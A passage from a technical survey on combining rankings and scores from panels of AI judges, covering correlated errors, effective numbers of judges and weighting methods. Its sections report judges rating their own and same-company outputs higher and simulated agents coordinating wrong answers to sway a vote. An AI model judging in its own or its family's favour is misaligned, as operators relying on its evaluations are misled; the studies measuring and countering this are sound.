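The GSM8K row shows that agreement with Arena has little to do with correctness. Ranking the models by correct answers gave an order almost unrelated to Arena's, while the panel's order differed from Arena's by only one pair. One likely reason is that the models solved nearly all of these problems, so their scores for correctness would differ little. The judges' instructions for mathematics also covered rigour and clarity, which Arena voters may care about too. The panel's agreement with Arena is encouraging for an operator who wants answers that people will like, but it is little guide to whether those answers are correct.

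Averaging over questions helped a great deal. On Creative Writing, tau rose from 0.424 for a typical single question to 0.867 for the whole benchmark, which means the number of pairs out of order fell from about four to one. Mistakes specific to one question tend to cancel over a hundred questions, so an operator with only one question doesn't get this benefit.

### Judges who rank their own work

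To measure self-preference, Gao and colleagues compared four ways of placing each model. The first is the average place the model gave its own answers, and the second is the average place the other five models gave them. The last two come from Kemeny rankings, one using the full ballots and one treating each judge's placing of its own answer as missing. On GenOverall, where 1 is the best place and 6 the worst, the averages were as follows.

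| Model | Own placing | Others' placing | Kemeny, full ballots | Kemeny, own placings removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November) | 2.52 | 2.93 | 2.40 | 2.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.31 | 2.43 | 2.33 | 2.35 |
| GPT-4o (May) | 3.63 | 3.73 | 3.48 | 3.60 |
| GPT-4o (August) | 4.15 | 4.34 | 4.60 | 4.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 3.02 | 3.93 | 3.98 | 4.02 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.21 | 4.07 | 4.21 | 4.13 |

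All six models ranked themselves higher than the others ranked them. Over ten sets of questions, this pattern holds in only 43 of 60 cases, although the paper describes it as consistent across all its benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked itself higher than the others did on all ten sets, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked itself lower on seven. Correcting every judge's self-ranking by the same amount would therefore make some of the rankings worse.

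Removing the models' placings of themselves changed the Kemeny results by only 0.11 places on average. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that aggregation reduces self-preference, which it does, but mostly because each judge is only one of six. On GenOverall, the average gap between a model's placing of itself and the other judges' placings of it is 0.43 places, and a plain average of the six placings would reduce the effect of that gap to 0.07 places. These figures therefore don't show that Kemeny resists self-preference better than a simpler rule.

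Dropping the self-placings also didn't bring the panel closer to Arena. One reason may be that it removes votes. The makers of A and B no longer compare A with B, which leaves four judges on every pair instead of six. Dropping self-placings also can't remove any favouritism within a family of models, since each GPT-4o version still ranks the other two.

### Ballots of three outputs instead of six

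A full ballot takes more work as the number of outputs grows. In a further test, Gao and colleagues had each judge rank only three of the six outputs. They assigned the outputs using an expander graph, a pattern that has few links but leaves no group of outputs poorly connected to the rest. This avoids the problem described earlier, in which no judge compares outputs from one group with outputs from another.

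Six full ballots contain 90 comparisons, while six short ones contain 18, or little more than one judge per pair. The researchers report that the correlations with human rankings were distributed nearly the same way for full and short ballots. They show these distributions only in a chart, which covers four benchmarks and a different set of six models, from Qwen and DeepSeek. Their conclusion that the method can handle large pools of models is an extrapolation, because the test included only six.

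### Peer scores and factual accuracy

An answer key tests correctness better than a leaderboard does. In *PeerRank* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026, later revised and retitled *Agents-as-Peers*), twelve commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, wrote 35 questions each. Every model then answered all 420 questions and scored all the answers from 1 to 10. The final ranking uses each model's average score from the other eleven, so the experiment averages scores rather than combining rankings.

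The researchers repeated the judging on 264 questions from TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test with an answer key. A model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.904 with its average score from the other models and 0.538 with the score it gave itself. Both figures are imprecise because there were only twelve models. If the twelve were a random sample, rough 95% intervals would be 0.69 to 0.97 for peer scores and slightly below zero to 0.85 for self-scores. The data clearly show that peer scores follow accuracy, but how much better they are than self-scores is less certain.

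These correlations are for rankings of models, and even a mediocre judge can rank models well over many questions. Suppose one model is right on 90% of questions and another on 50%, with only the first right on 45% and only the second right on 5%. A judge prefers the right answer 70% of the time when exactly one is right, and otherwise guesses. Over 264 questions, there is a more than 99% chance that this judge will prefer the better model's answer on most of them. But on any one question where only one model is right, the judge still has a 30% chance of choosing the wrong answer.

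A check by hand suggests a similar gap between judging models and judging answers. One of the researchers scored 600 answers to the models' own questions. On the 540 answers that could be matched with peer scores, the correlation between the researcher's scores and the peer scores was 0.520. The true agreement could be higher, because about 90% of the answers the researcher could assess scored at least 7 out of 10, and a correlation is lower when most answers are about equally good. Of the 57 answers that scored below 7, 34 contained wrong or incomplete information about current events. The models had web search results when answering such questions but no web access when judging, so they had little chance of noticing these errors.

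The experiment also measured how presentation affected the judgments. The models judged every answer three times: with names visible and the order shuffled, with names hidden and the order fixed, and with names hidden and the order shuffled. Comparing the first and third conditions isolates the effect of names. Comparing the second and third shows some effect of position, but less clearly. Each model's answers stayed in the same slot throughout the second condition, so a strong model in the first slot would make that slot look favourable.

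Differences in the judges' strictness had very little effect on the ranking. When the researchers rescaled each judge's marks to the same average and spread, no model moved more than two places. This fits the argument in the first section that strict judges do little harm when every judge scores every output. The order changed more when the researchers converted the same marks into wins and losses and calculated Elo ratings. The rank correlation with the original order was 0.755, compared with 0.979 after rescaling. Elo ignores the size of each difference, and when ratings are updated after every match, they also depend on the order of the matches.

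Answering the questions took 35 minutes, but one complete round of judging, with names hidden and the order shuffled, took 233 minutes. For a fixed number of questions, the number of scores grows roughly with the square of the number of models, so shorter ballots like those in the previous experiment are attractive.

### Judges who contradict themselves

An AI judge that compares outputs two at a time can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The Condorcet cycles in earlier sections came from combining consistent ballots, but this one comes from a single judge. In *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues had several models compare ten answers to each question in pairs. GPT-4o's preferences contained at least one cycle on 64% of the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark and 38% of the problems in the MATH benchmark.

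These figures make the judges look less reliable than they are. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and one mistake about two answers that are far apart in quality is enough to create a cycle. If the answers had a clear order and a judge got each pair wrong independently 3% of the time, about two thirds of questions would contain a cycle. When the answers are nearly equal in quality, cycles are even weaker evidence of a poor judge.

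Judges who submit complete rankings, like those in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, can't produce a cycle on a single ballot. They must settle any contradiction in their preferences to complete the ranking, so the operator never learns about it.

How a rule handles cycles can matter more than how often cycles occur. *LLaMA-Berry* (2024), a method for solving competition mathematics, uses a model to compare candidate solutions in pairs and then applies an "enhanced Borda count". It first fills in implied preferences, so if A beats B and B beats C, A is also counted as beating C. It then ranks solutions by how many others each one beats.

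Filling in implied preferences is harmless when there is no cycle, but one mistake can make every solution tie. Suppose the model compares ten solutions correctly, except that it prefers the worst to the best. The best beats the second, the second beats the third, and so on down to the worst, which beats the best. By implication, every solution then beats every other, so all ten tie. Without the added preferences, the best and second-best solutions would have eight wins each, and the rest would stay in nearly the right order.

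Hu and colleagues remove cycles before they fill in any preferences. They add up the judges' pairwise votes and look for the fewest votes they can remove to leave no cycle, which is the problem the Kemeny rule solves. They use a heuristic that builds the order step by step rather than an exact search. It places outputs that beat none of the others at the bottom and outputs that lose to none at the top. When there are no such outputs, it takes the one whose votes for exceed its votes against by the most. Finally, they rank each output by how many others it beats directly or through a chain of the remaining preferences.

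### Choosing one answer from ten

Hu and colleagues tested whether this procedure selects better answers. Qwen2-72B wrote ten answers to each question, and three much smaller models, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, compared them. The table's benchmark columns give the percentage of correct answers. The average also includes two benchmarks not shown. One of these, AlpacaEval, measures how often a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer.

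| How the answer was chosen | HumanEval | MATH | GSM8K | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer from Qwen2-72B, no judging | 57.9 | 72.8 | 84.7 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2-72B as the only judge, cycles removed | 68.9 | 75.3 | 87.5 | 55.0 |
| Three small judges, majority vote | 66.2 | 74.8 | 86.4 | 53.7 |
| Three small judges, votes added, cycles kept | 69.3 | 74.3 | 87.2 | 54.9 |
| Three small judges, votes added, cycles removed | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.8 | 57.0 |

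The full procedure beat a majority vote of the same judges by 3.3 points on average and the much larger single judge by 2.0. Without removing cycles, the panel did slightly worse than the larger judge. The advantage therefore came from combining several judges with a rule that resolves contradictions.

The method also beat *PRD* (2023), an early way of giving better judges more weight. In *PRD*, models compare one another's answers, and the procedure recalculates weighted scores from these comparisons until the scores settle. With the same three small judges, *PRD* averaged 54.1, only 0.3 points above the majority vote.

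A weak worker can still be a useful judge. Mistral-7B solved only 23% of the HumanEval problems itself, but when it chose among Qwen2-72B's answers, its choice was correct 67% of the time, compared with about 58% for a random choice. On MATH, its choice was correct 74% of the time, but this was less than two points better than chance because 73% of Qwen2-72B's attempts were correct.

Hu and colleagues also prove that if judges err independently and are right more than half the time, the chance that their method fails to recover the true order falls exponentially as the panel grows. But the guarantee requires far more judges than the experiment had. For a complete order of ten outputs and judges who are right on 90% of pairs, it takes 94 judges to bring the bound on the chance of failure below 5%. With three judges, the bound is above 100% and guarantees nothing, so only the experiment supports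 using the method with small panels.

### Ranked votes from a single model

A common way to improve a model's answers, called self-consistency, is to ask it the same question several times and take the most frequent answer. *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and Huang, 2025) replaced the single answers with rankings. The model responded to each question eight times, with some randomness, and each response ended with a list of possible answers from most to least likely. A voting rule then combined the eight lists. One of the rules, mean reciprocal rank, gives an answer 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on.

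The table shows average accuracy over six sets of questions, three of them multiple-choice.

| Model | Majority vote | Instant-runoff | Borda | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 62.5 | 65.2 | 64.7 | 65.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 60.1 | 64.8 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 51.7 | 54.6 | 53.9 | 54.3 |

Every ranked rule beat the majority vote for all three models, by 2 to 5 points. The three ranked rules differed from each other by at most 1.1 points. A ranking helps most when first choices split. If eight responses divide their first places among several answers, the second places can show which of those answers also had support in the other responses.

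Instant-runoff did as well as the other rules here, although it was by far the worst in the experiment by Gao and colleagues. It only had to pick a winner here, rather than order all six outputs as it did in that experiment. This makes it more likely that the earlier result came from how it ordered the lower places or from how the researchers programmed it.

The gains varied by model and task. With Llama-3.2-3B, the majority vote was right on 61.8% of algebra problems, and the ranked rules were right on 67.3% to 71.3%. On date questions, Borda was 0.8 points worse than the majority vote for the same model. For Qwen-2.5-3B, the ranked rules improved accuracy on date questions by 11 to 13 points.

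Some of the improvement may come from the prompt rather than the voting. Wang and colleagues gave the model examples that discussed every option before ranking them, and comparing the options may have led to better first choices. Counting only the first places in the ranked responses would help separate the two effects. If this count did nearly as well as Borda, the improvement would be due mainly to the prompt rather than the ranking rule.

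The eight responses also don't meet the jury theorem's assumption of independent judges, because they come from one model and a false claim in its training data can appear in all of them. Ranked voting can select a correct answer that several responses rank second, but if most responses rank it near the bottom, the rules will choose something else.

Average accuracy also combines questions on which the voters were unanimous with those on which they were divided. To find out when agreement is good evidence, a researcher would need to group the questions by how closely the ballots agreed, for example using Kendall's W, and compare accuracy between the groups. This is possible with questions that have an answer key, like most of those used by Hu and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, but not with a leaderboard, which ranks the models without showing which of them answered a given question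 correctly.

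## How many independent judgements a panel of AI judges holds

Judges that run on the same model can all make the same mistakes, so operators usually choose judges from different companies. This helps only if those companies' models make different mistakes, which researchers can check on questions with known answers.

### From correlated errors to an effective number

Each judge gets a mark of 1 for every question it judges wrongly and 0 for every question it judges correctly. Suppose these marks have the same variance $v$ for every judge, and the marks of any two judges have correlation $\rho$. The correlation is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they err on exactly the same questions.

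The share of $k$ judges who get a question wrong is the average of their marks. To find the variance of this average, add the $k$ variances to the $k(k-1)$ covariances, which each equal $\rho v$, and divide by $k^2$:

$$\frac{kv + k(k-1)\rho v}{k^2} = \frac{v}{k}\,[1+(k-1)\rho].$$

With $n$ fully independent judges, the variance would be $v/n$. The two variances are equal when

$$n = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

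This $n$ is the effective number of judges. The statistician Leslie Kish published the formula in 1965 for surveys in which some respondents resemble one another.

### Nine models from seven families

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The models judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge says whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or leaves it open. In AlphaNLI, the judge chooses the more plausible of two hypotheses. A hundred people had labelled every item, and their most common label counted as correct.

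On MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the effective number of judges was

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = \frac{9}{4.128} = 2.18.$$

The table also includes RewardBench, a test in which judges choose the better of two answers. The last column gives Kohli's estimate of how accurate the panel would be if the same judges erred independently. To get it, he measured how often each judge confused each pair of labels on easy, medium and hard items, then simulated each judge's votes separately.

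| Dataset | Mean error correlation | Effective number of judges | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by two items in a thousand. But the best judge changed from Qwen3-32B on MNLI to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI, so an operator would need known answers to find the best judge for each task. The best judge also changed with the task in the experiment by Gao and colleagues. On MNLI, the nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average, so the panel did 4.5 percentage points better than a judge picked at random would do on average.

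The effective number describes how much the share of wrong judges varies, and it does not translate directly into accuracy. As a rough check, if judges are each right 67.5% of the time on two-option questions, two independent judges who toss a coin when they disagree are also right 67.5% of the time, while three who take a majority vote are right 75%. The real panel's 72% lies between these figures, which fits an effective number of a little over two.

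More judges of the same kind would add little. As $k$ grows, the formula approaches $1/\rho$, which on MNLI is $1/0.391 \approx 2.6$ independent judgements. Five judges already give 1.95, and a hundred would give 2.52. This limit applies only if new judges are as closely correlated with the panel as its present members are, so a judge that makes different mistakes could raise it.

Choosing judges from different companies didn't make their mistakes independent. Pairs from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Rewording the instructions or reversing the order of the labels hardly changed the effective number. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and reduced the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

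### What a unanimous verdict was worth

All nine judges chose the same label on 319 of the MNLI items, and that label was correct on 290 of them (90.9%). On the 681 items where at least one judge dissented, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. Agreement was therefore useful evidence, but much weaker than it would be if the judges were independent, as the jury theorem assumes. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same accuracy would be wrong on about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts, while this panel was wrong on 9.1%.

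The judges were also unanimous far more often than independent judges would be. Nine independent judges who are each correct 68% of the time would all be correct on about 3% of items, but these nine were all correct on 29%. They were all wrong on 51 items, including the 29 on which they all chose the same wrong label.

Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Kohli took equal numbers of items with low, medium and high disagreement among people, and the most common label on a disputed item may be just a popular opinion. He therefore repeated the calculation on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed. The effective number rose only to 2.67, so ambiguity explains a small part of the shortfall.

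People did better by the same measure. Kohli drew ten human labels for each item and found effective numbers of 5.79 on MNLI, 4.78 on SNLI and 4.03 on AlphaNLI. By the formula, these correspond to error correlations between 0.08 and 0.16. The comparison favours people somewhat, because the human majority supplied the correct labels. If most people misread an item in the same way, their mistake counted as the right answer, and a model that read it correctly counted as wrong.

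### From pairs to full rankings

In most of Kohli's tasks the judges assign a label, while the judges in this report rank outputs. RewardBench is closer because its judges choose between two answers, which is the smallest possible ranking. Its effective number was 1.99, the lowest of the four datasets in the table. All nine judges also favoured the answer shown first, although the test randomised the order and the instructions warned against this bias.

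A version for longer rankings would need tasks whose true order is known. For every pair of outputs, the researcher would record whether each judge had reversed it, then correlate these errors between judges. Kendall's tau between ballots would not be enough to show whether judges are independent, because accurate judges submit similar ballots even when they are. The pairs on one ballot aren't separate observations, because a judge who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C. The margin of error should therefore depend on the number of tasks, not the number of pairs.

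The result would also depend on what the operator wants from the panel, because errors that judges share only in the lower places don't affect the winner. To measure how shared errors affect the winner, the researcher could simulate a panel whose judges make their usual ranking errors independently, count the ballots under Borda or Kemeny, and compare how often the best output wins with how often the real panel chooses it.

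### Different models with the same wrong answers

Nine judges are a small sample of the models available. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. It compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard.

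On HELM, two such models agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. On the Hugging Face questions, which mostly had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Kohli instead measures whether judges fail on the same items. Both problems affect a panel, since judges who fail together do the most damage when they also choose the same wrong answer.

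Even models with nothing in common would agree more often than if they picked at random, because well-written wrong answers mislead people and models alike. But agreement was also higher between models from the same company and, on the Hugging Face data, between models with the same architecture.

Accuracy mattered more on HELM. Kim and colleagues estimate that two models whose accuracy is one standard deviation above average give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both miss, compared with about 60% for two average models. One possible reason is that mistakes in the answer key make accurate models appear wrong in the same way. Whatever the cause, replacing weak judges with strong ones may make a panel more accurate but less varied.

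The researchers also used models as judges, with each judge marking another model's answer correct if it matched the judge's own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. Shared errors can therefore make the judges on a panel agree both with one another and with a worker who has made the same mistake.

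*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on legal questions. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of the fifteen was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, which the paper presents as evidence that the group knows the answer. This is weak evidence, because fifteen random guesses at a question with four options would include the right one 98.7% of the time.

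### Estimating skill without an answer key

An operator who doesn't know the correct answers can try to work out which judges to trust from their votes alone. Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979. When judges mark many outputs as correct or incorrect, the method starts by treating the majority's verdicts as true and estimates how often each judge matches them. It then gives more weight to the judges that match more often, recalculates the probable verdicts, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

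In the usual form, each judge has two accuracies: $\alpha$, the chance of accepting a correct output, and $\beta$, the chance of rejecting an incorrect one. If judges err independently, the best weight is

$$w = \log\frac{\alpha\beta}{(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)}.$$

A judge that accepts 90% of correct outputs and rejects 80% of incorrect ones gets a weight of $\log 36$, or about 3.6. When the two accuracies are equal, this formula gives twice the log-odds weight from the section on the true order. The factor of two makes no difference when it applies to every judge.

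The method needs many tasks, because one verdict is almost no evidence of a judge's skill. It also needs judges whose errors are independent. A large group of similar judges often forms the majority, so the first step estimates that its members are highly accurate. Their votes then get more weight, which moves the estimated verdicts closer to theirs and raises their estimated accuracy further in the next round.

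*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) reports this failure. Thirteen agents running on five base models answered multiple-choice questions. The six that used Llama 3.2 were right on only 43 to 49% of 160 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. Dawid-Skene's answers matched the most common answer among those six on 98.8% of the questions and were 50.0% accurate, compared with 62.4% for a simple majority vote. On simulated agents that made independent errors, the same program was 99.2% accurate and the majority vote 97.8%, so the shared errors caused the failure.

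### Giving more weight to judges who are close to the others

Proximity weighting applies the same idea directly to rankings. In *Frustratingly Easy Truth Discovery for Rank Aggregation*, Meir, Amir and colleagues calculate each judge's average Kendall tau distance to the other judges and give more weight to judges with a small average. They then combine the rankings using a weighted Borda or Kemeny rule.

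To see why this can work, consider one pair of outputs. Two judges with error rates $f_i$ and $f_j$ disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. If they err independently, this has probability $f_i(1-f_j) + (1-f_i)f_j$. Averaged over the other judges, whose mean error rate is $\mu$, judge $i$'s expected rate of disagreement is

$$\mu + (1-2\mu)f_i.$$

As long as $\mu$ is below 1/2, worse judges disagree more with the rest. An operator can estimate $\mu$ from the average disagreement across the whole panel and then solve for each judge's error rate.

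One of the paper's examples has five ballots on outputs whose true order is a, b, c, d, e.

| Ballot | Pairs in the wrong order | Average distance to the other ballots |
|---|---|---|
| b, a, c, d, e | 1 | 2.5 |
| a, b, c, e, d | 1 | 2.5 |
| a, b, d, c, e | 1 | 2.0 |
| a, d, b, c, e | 2 | 2.75 |
| b, a, e, d, c | 4 | 3.25 |

The distances identify the worst two ballots without using the true order, but that doesn't improve the result here. An equal Borda count returns a, b, d, c, e, with c and d reversed. Weighting each ballot by the inverse of its average distance gives the same order, partly because the ballot with the most weight also reverses c and d.

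The method can go badly wrong when several judges share their errors. Suppose a panel has three copies of one model, which always vote alike and are right about a pair 60% of the time. Four other judges err independently and are right 75% of the time. Each copy disagrees with each of these four judges 45% of the time and never with the other copies, so its average disagreement with the rest of the panel is 30%. The four better judges disagree with one another 37.5% of the time and with the copies 45% of the time, for an average of 41%.

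Solving for the error rates as above makes the copies appear 88% accurate and the others 67%, although the copies are actually the worst judges. The log-odds weights are then about 2.0 for each copy and 0.7 for each of the others, so the copies win every disagreement with a combined weight of 6.1 against 2.8. The panel's accuracy falls to 60%, compared with 72% under equal votes. With weights proportional to similarity, the paper's default, the copies still need one other judge to agree with them to win, and accuracy stays at 72%.

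Meir and colleagues allow for this in their general theorem, which subtracts a term for biases that a judge shares with the rest of the panel. In their example with rankings, the true order is A, B, C, but nearly every judge submits A, C, B. A judge who submits B, A, C and one who submits C, B, A are then equally far from the majority's ranking. Proximity therefore gives them the same score, although the first has one pair wrong and the second has all three wrong.

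### Counting a bloc as one vote

The opposite approach gives less weight to judges who agree too closely. Berti-Equille's method groups agents either by base model or by whether their answers match more often than a chosen threshold, then divides one vote among the members of each group. It starts with a weighted vote, then estimates each agent's reliability and updates the answers as Dawid-Skene does, but keeps the smaller weights for agents in large groups.

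Grouping by base model raised accuracy on the 160 MMLU questions from 62.4% to 71.6%. On 10,000 questions, accuracy rose less, from 67.4% to 70.7%, but the gain was still statistically significant. Nearly all of that gain came from the weights, since stopping after the first vote gave almost the same accuracy.

The method also helps against false identities. Berti-Equille added simulated agents who all gave the same wrong answer to each question in ARC, a science test. The majority vote's accuracy collapsed once these agents outnumbered the others. Grouping agents by base model kept accuracy at about 86% no matter how many simulated agents she added. When the simulated agents hid that they belonged together, grouping by agreement still gave about 72%. She didn't test attackers who add random differences to their answers to avoid being grouped.

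The members of a bloc may agree because they are right, in which case the discount discards good votes. The table extends the example with three copies and four independent judges.

| Counting method | Copies 60% accurate, others 75% | Copies 90% accurate, others 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 72% | 90% |
| Proximity weights (log-odds) | 60% | 90% |
| Copies share one vote | 86% | 84% |

Berti-Equille found the same reversal with real models. She formed hundreds of smaller panels from her thirteen agents. On MMLU, grouping by base model beat the majority vote in 98% of the randomly chosen panels where the largest group was not the most accurate, but lost to it in 84% of those where the largest group was the most accurate. She tested two statistics that an operator could calculate without known answers, and neither reliably separated the two cases.

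### Modelling which judges vote together

Instead of a fixed discount, an operator can estimate how strongly each pair of judges is linked. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, use a formula that physicists developed for magnets. Let $x_i$ be 1 if judge $i$ votes yes and 0 if it votes no. Once the true label is fixed, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

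$$\exp\Big(\sum_i a_i x_i + \sum_{i<m} b_{im}\, x_i x_m\Big).$$

The number $a_i$ measures how readily judge $i$ votes yes, and the link $b_{im}$ measures how much judges $i$ and $m$ tend to vote yes together. Both numbers can depend on the true label. If every link is zero, the judges are independent. If the links are the same for both labels, the best rule is still a weighted vote. If the links differ between labels, agreement between particular judges is itself evidence about the label, so the best rule also uses pairs of votes. A program can estimate all these numbers from unlabelled data by alternately estimating the labels and the parameters, much as Dawid-Skene does.

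The paper uses an example with three judges to show the danger of assuming independence. For one set of votes, treating the judges as independent gives a 97% chance that the label is 1, when the correct figure is 4%. Those votes occur on only about one item in 400, however. Over all possible votes in the example, assuming independence lowers accuracy from 86.2% to 83.8%.

Balasubramanian and colleagues also tested the method with six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The judges decided whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a summary was correct.

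| Task | Equal votes | Weighted votes, independence assumed | Ising, same links for both labels | Ising, separate links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Toxicity | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Summaries | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

The fuller model beats weighted voting by a large margin, 7 or 8 points. But the paper doesn't compare it with the best single judge, so it doesn't answer Kohli's objection that one good judge may do as well. With six judges, the fuller model has 42 judge parameters, which the researchers estimated from 1,000 to 3,000 items per task. The model covers only yes-or-no votes. Applying it to rankings would mean treating each pair of outputs as a separate vote, which ignores that each ballot must be a consistent order.

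### Separating quality from shared tastes

Judges may also agree because they share a preference, for example for long answers. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate such preferences from quality using the judges' numerical scores.

One version of CARE starts from the inverse of the scores' covariance matrix. Each entry in this inverse shows how two judges' scores are related when the other judges' scores are held fixed. CARE splits the inverse into two parts. The first has few non-zero entries and represents direct links between particular judges, while the second represents a few hidden factors that influence many judges. CARE treats the strongest hidden factor as quality and weights each judge by how closely its scores follow that factor.

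The other version is for verdicts and preferences. It sorts the judges into three groups that seem independent once the hidden factors are fixed, and uses how scores vary across all three groups to separate the factors. In both versions, the scores alone don't show which factor is quality. If the judges' strongest shared tendency were to reward length, the first version would treat length as quality. The paper suggests using a small set of human-rated outputs where this is a risk.

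The tests used 11 to 20 small models as judges on twelve datasets. On the six with numerical scores, CARE had a lower average error than every alternative. The largest reduction compared with majority voting was on UltraFeedback, where the average error fell 26.8%, from 0.851 to 0.623. But majority voting is a poor way to combine numerical scores. Averaging them gave an error of 0.686, and CARE's was 9% lower than that.

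The paper's average error reductions, 12.75% against majority voting and 17.37% against simple averaging, come from adding up the errors of all six datasets. One dataset has errors of around 30 and the others have errors below 3, so it dominates the totals. Averaging the six percentage reductions instead gives 17.6% and 15.2%.

One version or the other came first on five of the six datasets with verdicts or preferences, but an operator would have to know which version to use. On SHP, a set of human preferences between posts, one version was right 69.5% of the time and the other 54.3%, while a majority vote was right 62.6% of the time.

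### Does CARE contradict Kohli?

Kohli concludes that better counting can't overcome correlated errors, because the methods he tested closed at most 11% of the gap. CARE appears to do better. *From many voices to one*, an earlier version of the CARE work by Zhao, Shin and colleagues, reported error reductions of up to 25.15%, which Kohli cites as 25%.

The two percentages have different denominators, since one is a share of Kohli's gap and the other is a share of the panel's errors. Kohli's gap is the difference between the panel's accuracy and that of his simulated independent panel. On AlphaNLI it is 7.6 points, from 88.7% to 96.3%. Dawid-Skene raised accuracy to 89.5%, which closes 10.5% of the gap, the best result among the methods he considers stable. The same improvement lowers the panel's error rate from 11.3% to 10.5%, a 7% reduction. On MNLI, a 25% reduction in errors would raise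 accuracy from 72% to 79% and close about a third of the 22-point gap.

So CARE's best result would be well above 11% if it carried over to Kohli's data, but nobody has shown that it does. Kohli didn't test CARE; he tested Dawid-Skene, weights based on each judge's known accuracy, and weights chosen to minimise correlated error. The last of these closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench, but he excludes it from the 11% figure because it did worse than majority voting on AlphaNLI. Zhao and colleagues used smaller judges, mostly measured a different kind of error, and didn't compare CARE with the best single judge.

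The measurements are therefore compatible. But the effective number describes an equal average of the judges, so it doesn't imply Kohli's further claim that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from such a panel, and that methods like CARE face the same limit. If two judges score quality accurately except that one adds one point to long outputs and the other adds two, their errors are perfectly correlated, and the formula gives an effective number of 1. Yet doubling the first judge's score and subtracting the second's removes the bonus. A long output of quality 6 gets scores of 7 and 8, and $2 \times 7 - 8 = 6$.

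The correction requires scores and an estimate of how much each judge rewards length. A ranking doesn't record how large that reward is, so an operator who collects only rankings loses much of the information that CARE uses.

Berti-Equille came closest to a direct test by running CARE, Dawid-Skene and a simplified Ising method on the same answers. CARE was right on 58.0% of the MMLU questions, compared with 62.4% for a majority vote. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, CARE scored 68.3%, compared with 65.0% for the majority vote. None of CARE's differences from the majority vote was statistically significant. The test was also hard for CARE. Berti-Equille had to turn each multiple-choice option into a separate yes-or-no item, and some of her agents gave identical answers, which the published program couldn't handle without a small adjustment.

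### Protection against broken judges

A judge may also fail independently of the others, for example by returning text that the program reads as a score of zero. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) replaces the average of the judges' scores with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores. The program starts from the average, weights each judge's score by the inverse of its distance from that point, calculates the weighted average and repeats from the new point.

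With only one quality to score, this is the ordinary median. If three judges give 7, 7 and 0, the average is 4.7 and the median is 7. If two of the three fail and return 0, the median is 0. The method works only while fewer than half the judges fail, and the same limit applies when they fail for a shared reason. If most of the judges are biased towards long answers, the median will be too.

Acharya and colleagues derive the same formula for the effective number of judges and report correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 among their judges, which cap that number at between 1.4 and 3.3. Most of their evidence comes from scores they deliberately corrupted, at rates of up to 50%. In practice, judges failed to return a readable score much less often, on average 0.6% of the time on one benchmark and 3.4% on another, although the smallest judge failed on 33% of the items in the second. Plain averaging was the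 better choice when errors were only random noise around the truth.

Panels that collect rankings already have some of this protection. Kemeny's rule also minimises the total distance to the ballots, and no ballot can be further from the consensus ranking than its complete reversal.

### What a few known answers add

Knowing some of the answers can help more than any of these corrections. Berti-Equille picked the agent that did best on twenty labelled MMLU questions, and on average it was right on 80.5% of the rest. Her method, which uses no labels, was right on 71.1%. On TruthfulQA and ARC, choosing an agent this way also beat every counting method she tested.

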